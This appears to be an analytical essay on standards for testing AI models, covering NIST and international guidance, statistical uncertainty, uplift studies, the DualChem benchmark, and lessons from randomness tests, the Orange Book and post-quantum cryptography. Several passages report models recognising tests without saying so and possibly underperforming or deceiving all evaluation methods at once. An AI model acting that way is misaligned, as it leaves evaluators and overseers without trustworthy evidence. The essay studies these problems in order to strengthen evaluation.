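Developers already combine different kinds of evidence. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its assessment of biological risks included automated tests, red-teaming by experts (attempts to get dangerous help from the model) and an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed stricter safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution. Some developers now also study models' internal activity.

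| Evidence | What testers observe | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Answers to fixed tasks | The model has seen the answers, or the scoring is faulty |
| Expert red-teaming | What skilled people can get the model to do | The experts run out of time or overlook an approach |
| Uplift trial | How much the model helps people | Few participants take part, or they are less skilled or determined than real attackers |
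| Study of internals | Activity inside the model | The tools misread the activity or miss the relevant part |

Most of these errors have different causes, which is encouraging. A leaked answer sheet does not help a participant in an uplift trial carry out an unfamiliar laboratory procedure. But some causes affect several methods at once. A model that can detect tests may perform below its ability when experts examine it as well as on a benchmark. The same people may also choose which dangers every method examines, and so overlook the same danger each time.

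Even a small shared cause of error can remove most of the benefit of using several methods. Suppose three methods each miss 10% of dangerous models. If their errors are independent, all three will miss only 1 dangerous model in 1,000. But if 5% of dangerous models recognise that they are being tested and deceive all three methods, all three will miss at least 50 in 1,000.

Studying a model's internals could help here, because it does not rely only on the model's visible behavior. Anthropic's readings of Mythos 5.2's internals connected awareness of a test to concrete choices in many of the model's records. However, a second model scored those records, and if it shares blind spots with the model under test, the two methods are less independent than they look. Tests with different names can also share a weakness. Desai and colleagues found that agreement between benchmarks sometimes depended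 more on answer format than on subject.

Cryptographers can give a mathematical reason for expecting hash functions to survive an attack on lattices, but AI testers have no comparable argument that one of their methods will work when another fails. To estimate how often two methods fail together, testers would need many cases in which they later learned whether a model had been dangerous, and few such cases exist.

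A standard would also need a rule for conflicting evidence. If any one of three methods can block a release, and each wrongly flags 10% of safe models, together they would block about 27% of safe models, assuming their errors are independent. Requiring all three to flag a model before blocking it would reduce that to 0.1%, but a dangerous model would then not be blocked if even one method missed it.

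## What published AI evaluation guidance fixes so far

Published guidance offers testers little advice on what to do when different methods give conflicting results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which consists of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, wrote *Best Practice* (2026) for outside organisations that test AI models. The guide suggests that many evaluators may find a "layered" approach useful, with automated tests alongside other kinds, but it leaves the interpretation of results out of scope.

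Its guide and the other main texts contain four kinds of provision: definitions, reporting requirements, test procedures, and pass marks. Some of these need much more settled science than others.

### The documents and their status

The main US text is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It comes from a NIST centre that began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST announced an initial public draft on 30 January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments until 31 March. As of early December, NIST's list of the centre's announcements included no final version. The network built its guide partly on this draft, so evaluators in ten jurisdictions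 may be relying on a text that NIST could still change.

On 24 November 2026, CAISSI released a draft on uplift, the extra ability people gain from using a model. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), lists the draft as NIST SP 2400-801. "SI" stands for super intelligence, which NIST now uses in some titles where it used to write "AI".

NIST is also trying to speed up the work of the private-sector bodies that write most formal standards. In its "zero drafts" pilot, NIST writes a thorough draft with help from the public and then submits it to one of these bodies as a proposal. The pilot covers documentation and testing. NIST wants the testing draft to fit with current and future standards on AI testing from ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations.

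The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter includes requirements for evaluations.

| Text | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 5723 | Vocabulary for trustworthiness | Published in 2022 |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Duties of developers | Final version of 10 July 2025 |
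| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | Draft of January 2026, comments closed |
| International Network's guide | Automated evaluation by outside testers | Completed in July 2026 |
| Zero draft on documentation | Public information about models and datasets | Draft of July 2026, comments closed in September |
| Zero draft on testing | General framework for testing | Still an outline at the end of July 2026 |
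| NIST SP 2400-801 | Uplift | Draft of November 2026, comments open until 22 February 2027 |

### Who wrote them and who could object

CAISI based AI 800-2 on its work with leading US AI organisations and on measurement research at NIST. Anyone could comment by email. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights and civil society groups praised the effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible, and asked NIST to expand it. Researchers at Princeton University went through the draft's practices one by one in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

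NIST said it did not plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2, though it might have to disclose them. It posted the comments on its post-quantum criteria in 2016. If a commenter found a serious weakness in AI 800-2, other evaluators may not hear of it until NIST revises the text.

NIST asked commenters which practices were missing, which were established and which were only "emerging", and whether anything was "incorrect, unclear, or otherwise problematic". It did not ask them to follow the practices faithfully and show that the result could still be misleading, which would have been the closest equivalent to breaking a candidate algorithm. A commenter could have done this anyway, but would have had less to gain than a cryptanalyst.

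The network developed its guide through meetings. In December 2025, CAISI hosted its members in San Diego with representatives of industry and technical organisations. In February 2026, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) listed agreed practices and open questions. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide's completion coincided with a July meeting in Seoul, which industry leaders and civil society organisations also attended.

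NIST noted that the consensus in San Diego reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including AI 800-2. The same people therefore influenced both the US draft and the international guide, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

The zero drafts have a more open process. NIST asks the public which topics to choose, publishes an outline, revises its drafts after each round of comments and makes all comments part of the public record. It still expects the text to change once a standards body takes over. NIST also asks for help in choosing material that is "mature enough for standardization". In 2025, it invited readers of the testing outline to point out anything "not ready for standardization", but it did not say how to judge whether material was ready.

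### Shared vocabulary

Among these texts, those from ISO and IEC go furthest in defining vocabulary. ISO/IEC TS 5723 defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. NIST uses this definition in its general framework for managing AI risks. The glossary of AI 800-2 adapts the same vocabulary's definition of robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance "under a variety of circumstances".

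The definition of robustness leaves testers to decide which circumstances to vary. One tester might make an AI agent's tools fail, while another might reword its instructions. The Princeton researchers found that agents often handled timeouts and similar failures well, but could fail when someone phrased the same request differently. The two testers could therefore use the same definition and reach opposite conclusions about the same agent.

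People who test AI models don't agree on what to call a test. The International Network uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks and "testing run" for several such sets. It notes that others often call the set of tasks a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole activity. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft NIST published in August 2026, describes a method for building customised assessments. TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and NIST asked commenters how to define and use all four terms.

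Definitions are fairly safe to fix early, because a committee can name a test before knowing whether it works and can revise a definition that causes confusion. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft vocabulary for attacks on machine-learning systems, with a new index of attacks on AI agents. It hopes to give other standards a common language while the field is still developing rapidly.

The exceptions are words such as "harmlessness", where people disagree about the property itself. An official definition would let testers measure the same thing, but whoever wrote it would also be deciding a dispute about what matters.

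### Reporting duties

The network wants evaluators to keep complete records of a model's inputs and outputs, including its interactions with the test environment. They should also record the model version, the exact version of the test code, the prompts and the settings, including any settings they tried and rejected. If safeguards were switched off, evaluators should note this and explain why.

These details can explain otherwise puzzling differences, such as the gap between the scores of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Results can also depend on which company runs the model. Two providers may offer the same model with different limits on input length, or store its internal numbers at different precision to save memory. Even when testers turn off deliberate randomness, answers can vary because of how a provider groups requests.

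AI 800-2 also covers sharing details of an evaluation and qualifying the claims based on it. It treats the release of transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers strongly support this. They used transcripts from a customer-service test to check whether agents had followed the rules, and found that wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation for every model, which final scores would not have revealed. But transcripts usually contain the test questions, so publishing all of them exposes a hidden test set.

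Evaluators can follow a reporting rule without knowing how much each detail matters. Recording an irrelevant setting takes up only a little storage, and someone can go back to the records if the setting turns out to be important. This is a good reason to settle reporting duties before the science is mature. NIST's pilot is consistent with that view. By the end of July 2026, it had produced a full draft on documentation, with lists of fields to include, while the testing draft was still an outline. Documentation may also have been easier to draft because it is a narrower subject.

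The network asks testers to report any case in which a model says that it recognises a test, and to discuss how this might have affected the results. But it warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so, and calls measuring this "an open line of research". An honest evaluator who followed the guidance would therefore miss most cases with a model like Claude Opus 4.6, which usually recognised AISI's tests but rarely disclosed it.

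### Procedures for running a test

The network's most specific procedure deals with a common mistake. Evaluators often try several prompts and settings to get the best performance from a model, a process called capability elicitation. If they choose the best prompt using the same questions they report results on, the score will be too high, because some of that prompt's advantage is luck. The network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets:

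- two to five questions for trying things out;
- typically 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings;
- typically 20–30% for the final result, which evaluators should not look at while tuning.

It describes these percentages as a rule of thumb, since the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

Another procedure, for tests in which a second AI model grades the answers, is to compare its grades with human grades on a representative sample. The network recommends limiting cheating by cutting off internet access where a task does not need it, isolating the test environment and searching the transcripts for shortcuts. It also recommends starting with small runs, so that a bug does not spoil a large and expensive one.

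These procedures can be settled now because they protect against errors that researchers already understand, and evaluators can carry them out on any model. It is harder to decide whether every model should get the same prompt. Identical prompts make the comparison simple, but a prompt that suits one model may hide another's abilities. The network insists on identical scoring rules but lets the prompts depend on the purpose of the test. This is sensible advice, but it does not fix the procedure, since two competent evaluators could follow the guide and use different prompts.

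It also covers only existing automated tests, mostly of capability. It excludes red-teaming, tests of AI agents, uplift studies and tests of how a model tends to behave, all of which decisions about dangerous models depend on heavily. The network says that many of its practices also apply to agents and that it may address the excluded areas later.

The Princeton researchers want NIST to add procedures for measuring reliability. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, and ran each task five times. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Average accuracy can hide whether an agent's failures are predictable. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time and always fails on the same 30% of tasks, its owner can keep those tasks away from it. The owner can't do that if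 the agent fails on different tasks each time. AI 800-2 treats the number of attempts mainly as a choice between cost and uncertainty, whereas the researchers would make repeated runs a basic requirement. They describe their findings as preliminary because they used only a few benchmarks.

The EU code is more demanding but less specific. According to the network, an appendix to the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it comes from what the test is supposed to vary or measure rather than a flaw in the setup, and externally valid if it also holds in actual use.

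A developer can work towards internal validity and reproducibility with the procedures above. External validity is harder to demonstrate, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and testers can't reliably tell when that happens. Given current science, developers may not be able to meet the code's external validity requirement in full, at least for tests of how a model tends to behave, so a regulator will have to decide what evidence is good enough.

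### What an evaluator's margin of error covers

The network asks evaluators to report uncertainty using standard errors, confidence intervals or something similar. This looks like a simple provision to follow.

Suppose a company hires an evaluator to measure a model's accuracy on a public benchmark of 800 questions. The evaluator explores with 4 questions, tunes the prompt on 596 and keeps the other 200 for the final result. The model tries each of those 200 five times. It gets 150 right every time and the other 50 right one time in five, so its accuracy is 80%.

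The evaluator could calculate a 95% confidence interval in at least three ways:

| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Treat all 1,000 answers as independent | 77.5–82.5% |
| Allow for chance in the model's answers to these 200 questions | 78.8–81.2% |
| Also allow for chance in which questions were on the test | 75.0–85.0% |

The widest interval comes from adding two sources of variation. With *n* questions and *k* attempts at each, the variance of the score is

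*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*),

where *B* measures how much the success rate differs between questions and *W* is the average variance between attempts at the same question. In this example *B* is 0.12 and *W* is 0.04, so the variance is 0.12/200 + 0.04/1,000 = 0.00064. Its square root, the standard error, is about 2.5 percentage points, and the interval extends nearly two standard errors in each direction.

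The narrowest interval, which leaves out *B*/*n*, is correct for estimating how the model would score if it took the same test again. A buyer who wants to know how it would do on other questions of the same type needs the widest one. Treating all the answers as independent produces an interval that looks plausible but is wrong for both purposes. If the only requirement is to report a confidence interval, an evaluator could use any of these methods.

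AI 800-2 distinguishes the two sources of variation. In a separate report, AI 800-3, NIST recommends that evaluators state the statistical model behind their analysis. NIST also applied a more elaborate type of statistical model to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. In many cases, this estimated uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

In the example, trying each question 50 times would only narrow the widest interval from 5.0 points either side to 4.8, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. Using separate sets of questions protects against an inflated score but makes the score less precise. If the benchmark had only 200 questions in total, the final set might contain 50, and the interval would widen to about 9.9 points either side.

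The calculation also assumes that the questions are a random sample of the tasks the buyer cares about, but people usually choose benchmark questions by hand. It assumes that the answer key is right, too. If the key wrongly rejected correct answers to 10 of the 200 questions, the score would be up to 5 points too low, and no confidence interval would show the error. The Princeton researchers found a related problem in their customer-service test, where grading errors made agents look overconfident. When they used only tasks with verified answers, almost all the agents predicted their own success more accurately.

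Contamination and unusual prompt formats can cause similar errors. As the Princeton researchers note, AI 800-2 acknowledges that an analysis "may not statistically account for factors such as prompt format". Evaluators can warn readers about these factors but often can't say how large their effects are.

### Measuring uplift

Uplift is harder to standardise than benchmark accuracy because it is a comparison between people. The network gives internet search as an example of the "status quo" that a study might compare a model with. Testers therefore have to decide what help the comparison group may use, and that decision can determine the result. A new model may help people much more than a search engine does but only slightly more than last year's model, which anyone may still be able to use.

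Recruiting enough people is difficult too. If 10% of novices could complete a task without the model and 20% could with it, a study would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the model raised the success rate from 1% to 2%, each group would need about 2,300. For a rare but very dangerous skill, even the smaller increase could matter.

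CAISSI's November draft could settle how testers design uplift studies and what they report. Testers can already use agreed statistical methods for comparing two groups, without waiting for a theory of AI behaviour. How much uplift is acceptable is a separate question, since the answer depends on how dangerous the task is and who might attempt it.

### The DualChem benchmark

DualChem, a benchmark that CAISSI helped to produce, measures something related to uplift at a much lower cost. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported its release on 28 October. The benchmark consists of 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale AI, which builds tests for businesses and governments, developed it under a partnership with the centre that began in February 2025.

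The government chose chemistry as DualChem's subject. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. DualChem uses realistic questions whose purpose is ambiguous, whereas earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the data are held out so that models cannot have seen them before. Outsiders therefore have the same difficulty checking the questions as they do with NIST's AI Technology Evaluation.

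Scale tested about 30 models. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models' judgments of how harmful a question could be often differed from those of experts. Even when a model identified that a question might have a harmful use, it usually answered. Scale's researchers had expected models to answer more often when the benefit was high and the risk low, and to refuse when the reverse was true, but they found no such pattern.

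Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. But the reported scores are for models on their own, and the study did not compare people who had a model with people who did not. A model with 67% accuracy might help a novice a great deal or hardly at all, depending on which questions it gets wrong and whether the novice can spot the errors. The results on refusals are easier to interpret because they describe something the models did.

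DualChem shows that a government can get a specialised test within about 20 months, even without a mature science of evaluation. Fenkell called the partnership a possible "blueprint" for other subjects. DualChem's value as evidence depends on whether its scores predict what people can do, which officials could learn only from uplift studies or similar work. Scale has a commercial interest in building more such tests, so it would be better for someone else to check this.

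### Pass marks

The network's guide sets no score that a model must reach. FedScoop's account of DualChem gives no cut-off either, and Fenkell said the government should analyse the results and make the policy decisions. The US government has a threshold for cyber capabilities, but it is classified.

The Princeton researchers suggest learning from aviation, where an aircraft system must meet a reliability target before it enters service, and the target depends on how serious a failure would be. They think similar thresholds could help people decide when to deploy AI. Setting and applying such a threshold would require agreement on which failures matter and how often each is tolerable, as well as a test that estimates how often they will happen in actual use. People could settle the tolerable rates through politics, without any advance in the science, but estimating the actual rates is difficult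 because the estimate has to hold outside the test.

A standard can set a pass mark early if the mark applies to the evaluator's work. It could, for example, require that an automated grader reach a minimum level of agreement with human graders before anyone relies on its grades. The right minimum would depend on the test, but evaluators could at least measure the agreement directly.

Setting a pass mark for the model itself requires evidence that the score predicts the harm. With DualChem, an official would also have to decide whether a high score should count for or against a model, because the same correct answer could help an industrial chemist or someone trying to make a weapon.

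## Earlier standards for tests: randomness checks and computer security ratings

NIST set pass marks for tests long before it worked on AI. In October 2000 it published SP 800-22, a collection of statistical tests for random number generators, with "Cryptographic Applications" in its title. In 2022 NIST decided to rewrite the document and reject its use for judging cryptographic generators. Security ratings for whole computer systems, which began with a US military standard in 1983, disappointed governments over a longer period and at greater expense.

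### What a randomness test computes

The current version of SP 800-22, *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Rukhin, Soto and colleagues, 2010), contains 15 tests, each with a decision rule. A tester collects output from the generator, typically a million bits, and compares some feature of it with what a fair coin would produce. The result is a P-value, the probability that a truly random sequence would look at least as unusual. The generator fails if the P-value is below 1%.

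The simplest test compares the number of ones and zeros. The software library docs.rs' *rng-entropy 0.5.0* does this in a few lines of code. It adds 1 for every one and subtracts 1 for every zero to get a total *S*. For *n* bits, the P-value is

*P* = erfc(|*S*| ÷ √(2*n*)),

where erfc is a standard function that converts the size of a deviation into a probability. Suppose a generator produces 100 bits, the recommended minimum, of which 58 are ones and 42 are zeros. Then *S* is 16 and *P* is about 0.11, so the generator passes. With 63 ones and 37 zeros, *S* would be 26 and *P* about 0.009, and it would fail.

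A generator that alternates between zero and one gets *P* = 1, the best possible result, though anyone could predict the next bit. Another test in the suite would catch this generator by counting runs of the same digit. In 100 bits, the alternating sequence has 100 runs, while a random one would have about 50.

Other predictable generators pass all the tests. For example, a programmer could use the AES cipher to encrypt the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on with an all-zero key. The output would look random, but anyone who knew the method and the key could reproduce every bit. With a secret key, the same method would be secure and its output would look just as random. More statistical tests would not tell the two generators apart, because the difference is whether an attacker knows the key.

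The tests can also reject a useful generator. Suppose a physical noise source produces ones 51% of the time, with each bit independent of the others. In a million bits, *S* would be about 20,000 and the P-value practically zero. But an attacker who always guessed "one" would be right only 51% of the time, and an engineer could remove the bias by hashing the output.

### Saarinen's criticism and the unfinished revision

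Saarinen (2022), in *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests*, called SP 800-22 "not just irrelevant but actively harmful" and asked NIST to withdraw it. He examined the suite's nine example generators and found that none is secure, though many pass the tests. One adds the previous bit to the bit 127 places back and outputs whether the sum is odd, so anyone who sees 127 consecutive bits can calculate all the rest. Another produces an identical byte every 1,024 bytes, which a statistical test should detect but these do not.

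Rukhin and colleagues had warned that statistical testing "cannot serve as a substitute for cryptanalysis", though it might be useful as a first step. But when NIST launched the suite, it promised in its December 2000 bulletin that P-values would let people "easily and objectively interpret" the results and assess a generator's quality. Some people relied on that promise and overlooked the warning. Saarinen's example is *DNA synthesis for true random number generation* (Meiser, Koch and colleagues, 2020), which offered passing the tests as evidence that DNA synthesis was suitable, without analysing how much of the output an attacker could predict.

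NIST no longer relied on such tests to validate products. It had added four simple ones to its standard for cryptographic modules in 1994 and removed them in 2001. The harm Saarinen describes therefore occurs mainly outside NIST's own programme. He shows that people treated passing the tests as proof of security, but he does not identify a product that attackers broke after it had passed.

He would rather have testers study how a generator works. For a physical source, they would build a mathematical model of the process that produces the noise and check the raw output against it. For a generator based on a cipher, they would rely on the cryptanalysis of that cipher and check the program against known answers, as laboratories do with ML-KEM.

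NIST opened a review of SP 800-22 in August 2021. In April 2022 it announced that it would revise the document, "in particular rejecting its use for assessing cryptographic random number generators", but had not started a draft (NIST, 2022). In *Testing the Tests*, Riesinger and Fuß (2025) later found wrong example calculations in the text and bugs in the official software. At the end of May 2026, NIST's website still offered the 2010 version, with a note that NIST had decided to revise it. Withdrawing a document can be much faster than revising one. According to NIST's list of reviews, it withdrew an old specification for public-key systems in September 2021, four months after opening that review.

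The suite was still useful for finding faults. If a finished generator that is meant to produce evenly distributed bits gets a P-value of one in a billion, it is almost certainly faulty. A narrow failure means much less, because even a perfect generator fails each test 1% of the time. It would fail at least one of 15 tests about 14% of the time if the tests were independent. Because NIST published the tests and the software, outsiders could find the errors in both.

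A benchmark for dangerous answers can mislead in the same way as SP 800-22. It may reveal a real problem, but a good score shows only that the model handled those questions. This is a failure of construct validity, and the history of SP 800-22 suggests that a disclaimer will not prevent it. AI 800-2 recommends that evaluators qualify their claims, but a buyer may remember only the score.

### How the Orange Book rated computers

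In the 1960s, computers began to serve several users at once, and the US military needed to keep secret files from users without clearance. It first paid for research into secure systems, then decided in the late 1970s to rate commercial products. An NSA centre published the rating criteria in August 1983 as the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, usually called the Orange Book after its cover. Lipner took part in this work and reviewed the criteria before publication. His history, *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015), is the source of the counts below, which include repeated evaluations of some products.

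| Class | What it adds | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing; the product met no higher class | |
| C1 | Users can decide who may read their files | 1 |
| C2 | The system records what each user does and clears old data from reused storage | 32 |
| B1 | Files carry labels such as "Secret", which users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A more structured design, with a formal model of the security rules | 6 |
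| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse thoroughly | 5 |
| A1 | Mathematical verification of the design | 4 |

A vendor submitted a product, and a team of evaluators from the government and its research contractors decided which class it met. Vendors who had helped develop the criteria expected few problems. An early draft had named IBM's RACF, a security add-on for mainframes, as a candidate for C2, but in 1984 it received only C1. According to discussions at the time, RACF did not ensure that new files were free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this protection would slow the system down too much.

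Other disputes were about wording. The criteria required controls over "named objects", and vendors and evaluators disagreed about whether this included the channels that programs use to communicate with each other. Their online forum collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. In 1988 one contributor defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". People who had worked together for years wrote the criteria, but the evaluators who applied them lacked that shared experience. As a result, two competent teams might reach different results.

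The final text also left out the draft's examples of systems that should meet each class. NIST's post-quantum categories, by contrast, used a concrete reference, the search for an AES key. People still argued over Kyber-512, but both sides could make calculations against that reference.

The NSA centre had expected vendors to start with C2 and move up to B2 or higher. Only 15 of the 76 evaluations reached those higher classes, mainly because few customers wanted such systems. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, cancelled its high-security product in 1990 for lack of a market. A Navy experiment had also shown that the strict rules about labels made a system for military messages almost unusable. The government accepted the lower class, and its "C2 by '92" policy required C2 systems for national security information.

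### Ratings that came too late

Windows NT shows how slow the process could be. Microsoft began working with the evaluators in July 1992, according to its *C2 Security Overview*, and part of the evaluation was still going on three years later. Version 3.5 received a C2 rating, but only with networking and the floppy disk drive disabled (Linux Today, *NT scales C2 security heights*), and few offices would have used it that way.

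Windows NT 4.0 came out in 1996 and received its C2 rating in December 1999. Windows 2000 went on sale about ten weeks later without a rating, so customers who wanted a rated system had to buy the older version.

Microsoft (1999) announced the C2 rating together with NIST's approval of the cryptographic functions in several versions of Windows. It told customers that they now had "formal, third-party verification of the security" of Windows 95, 98, NT 4.0 and 2000, although for Windows 95 and 98 the approval covered only the cryptographic functions. Buyers could make the same mistake with these approvals as with a pass in SP 800-22, and Microsoft's wording encouraged it.

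More specific criteria would not have solved the timing problem. *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World* (2001) observes that even an excellent, detailed guide to securing one version of Linux would probably be obsolete within weeks and would not help anyone configure a different system.

### The Common Criteria

Other countries created their own schemes, and vendors had to get the same product evaluated several times. According to UC Davis (2026), European governments published a joint set of criteria in 1991 to replace their national ones. The Common Criteria, an international scheme, began to replace both the European criteria and the Orange Book in the late 1990s. By 2015, 17 countries were carrying out evaluations and nine more accepted the results.

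The Common Criteria treat a product's security features separately from how carefully the product was checked. A document called a protection profile can list the features expected of a type of product, such as a firewall. A scale from 1 to 7 rates how carefully the vendor developed the product and how rigorously it was evaluated. A product at level 4 may therefore have fewer protections than one at level 2.

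University of Texas at Austin's *Common Criteria Evaluations*, a set of lecture slides, gives typical costs:

| Level | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $100,000–170,000 | 4–6 months |
| 4 | $300,000–750,000 | 1–2 years |

These figures may leave out much of the vendor's own work. Under the Orange Book, vendors hired staff or contractors to write design documents that satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the programmers. Early Common Criteria evaluations required similar documents.

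### Whether rated products were more secure

Lipner concludes that rated products "fared no better under attack than any others". In the late 1990s, independent researchers began to publish security flaws in commercial software, and they found them in rated products too. The comparison was uncontrolled. Popular products attract more attackers, and most major vendors had their ordinary operating systems rated, so there were few similar unrated products to compare them with. Very few products reached the highest classes, so the result is little evidence about those classes. Lipner later created Microsoft's process for developing secure software, which gave him a stake in an alternative to ratings.

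The decisions of the people who ran the schemes are stronger evidence, because they had reason to defend their work. The members of the Common Criteria eventually decided that detailed examinations based on extensive design documents brought no benefit, and switched to narrow lists of features with tests that each one works. In 2014 the US scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

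Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, draws lessons from this history for AI in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a study he wrote for Microsoft. He calls setting standards and testing against them the closest thing there is to an answer, but "at best a partial success", and attributes much of the failure to politics and policy. Microsoft's overview of the research adds his observation that early design choices carry the "DNA" of their historical moment and are hard to undo later. The Orange Book's classes, for example, were meant for standalone computers, but vendors were soon selling computers to connect to networks.

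Some people who know the scheme well judge it more favorably. Schaefer, one of the Orange Book's main contributors, says in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that it distilled what many researchers considered the soundest proven principles for protecting shared computers. *Musings on a Book of Orange* (2013), written for the book's thirtieth anniversary, calls it a "seminal publication" whose classes were well thought out, but acknowledges that the classes did not suit other kinds of product.

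The Orange Book also had practical effects. Most major vendors added the controls needed for C2, which are now common, though Lipner doubts the book was necessary for this. Governments learned to accept one another's evaluations. *How Certification Systems Fail* says the book strongly influenced FIPS 140, the standard that laboratories now use to check post-quantum modules. Lipner still thinks the harm outweighed the good, because researchers and vendors spent years on features customers did not want.

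Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, is more hopeful about new technologies. On Microsoft's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, he says that with post-quantum cryptography and AI "you can actually set the standards at the beginning", whereas engineers built the internet without security in mind. But he warns against ticking boxes, and would use standards to get 80 or 90% of the way and judgement for the rest. The Orange Book was also an early standard, so it supports his warning more than his optimism.

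### Which is the closer model for AI evaluation

The computer security ratings are a closer precedent for AI evaluation than either SP 800-22 or the post-quantum process. SP 800-22 resembles a single benchmark, but a government deciding whether a company may release an AI model has a task more like that of the Orange Book's evaluators. It needs the developer's cooperation, has to interpret broad terms, and judges a product that, unlike ML-KEM, will soon change.

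The post-quantum process also kept the question of whether an algorithm was secure separate from whether products conformed to the standard. The Orange Book, by contrast, combined features, design quality and confidence in the result in one grade, which made it easy to read a C2 rating as a general assurance of security.

Lateness would be an even greater problem for AI. If a developer released a new model every four months, three to six newer models would be out by the end of an evaluation that took one to two years. CSET's *Repurposing the Wheel* (2023) recommends that US agencies set up procedures for re-testing AI systems as they change. Automated benchmarks make this feasible, because testers can rerun them on each new version much faster than an Orange Book team could examine an operating system. Expert red-teaming and uplift trials take longer than automated benchmarks.

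Saarinen wants testers to study how a random number generator works, while the Common Criteria members gave up detailed design reviews. A physical noise source can be simple enough to model mathematically, but an operating system is far more complicated, and its evaluators often read documents that vendors had written for them. Large AI models are closer to operating systems in this respect, so a developer's description of how a model works would be weak evidence of safety unless testers could check it against the model itself.

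## Responding to new attacks after the selection

Computer security ratings went out of date because vendors kept changing their products. ML-KEM doesn't change, but researchers can still make new discoveries about it. Someone appeared to have made one in April 2024, four months before NIST published its first standards.

### A false alarm

On 10 April 2024 Yilei Chen, a cryptographer at Tsinghua University in Beijing, posted *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*. The paper described a way for a quantum computer to solve noisy linear equations in polynomial time, so that doubling the size of the problem multiplies the work by at most a constant. Equations of this kind hide the private key in ML-KEM. Lattice cryptographers had assumed the work grows exponentially, so that doubling the size roughly squares the work.

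Chen pointed out that the algorithm did not apply to Kyber, because it needed errors that were smaller relative to the other numbers. If correct, though, it would have removed much of the reason for trusting lattices. No quantum computer could run it, so other researchers had to check the argument line by line. Within eight days, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had independently found a mistake in the ninth step. Chen could not repair it, so the main claim no longer held.

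If NIST had suspended its lattice standards in the first week, it would have had to reinstate them the following week. The mistake in the attack could also have been much harder to find. NIST would then have had to decide whether to publish the standards while it still didn't know if the attack worked.

### HAWK

An attack worked against HAWK, a candidate in NIST's second call for signatures. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) announced HAWK's promotion to the third round on 14 May, after 18 months of evaluation. NIST also warned that researchers still needed to understand HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" more fully.

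HAWK's designers started with a simple, well-known lattice. The public key is an awkward description of that lattice, and the private key is the transformation that connects the two. The cryptographers Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that an extra symmetry, a way of moving the lattice so that it lands exactly on itself, would help an attacker. With the right symmetry, the attacker could search a lattice with about half as many dimensions. At the time, they knew of no such symmetry that an attacker could use against HAWK.

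In July, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a new attack. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly helped to organise the project. Several copies of the model worked together, and one found a way to use the crucial idea after another had dismissed it as infeasible.

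The Hacker News gives Anthropic's estimates for all three versions of HAWK:

| Version | Purpose | Cost of attack before | Cost of attack after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Practice target for cryptanalysts | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | Actual use | 2¹⁵⁰ gates | 2¹⁰⁸ gates |
| HAWK-1024 | Actual use | 2²⁸⁸ gates | 2¹⁸² gates |

The attack on HAWK-256 now takes about 67 million times less computation. Anthropic released a program that should recover a working key in about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. The program then signs a message with the recovered key and checks that HAWK's reference software accepts the signature.

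Nobody can carry out an attack that takes 2¹⁰⁸ gates, so HAWK-512 remained safe in practice. But NIST's lowest security category requires attacks to take about 2¹⁴³ gates, so the attack left HAWK-512 35 bits short. By comparison, cryptographers had argued for years about a possible shortfall of 6 bits in Kyber-512.

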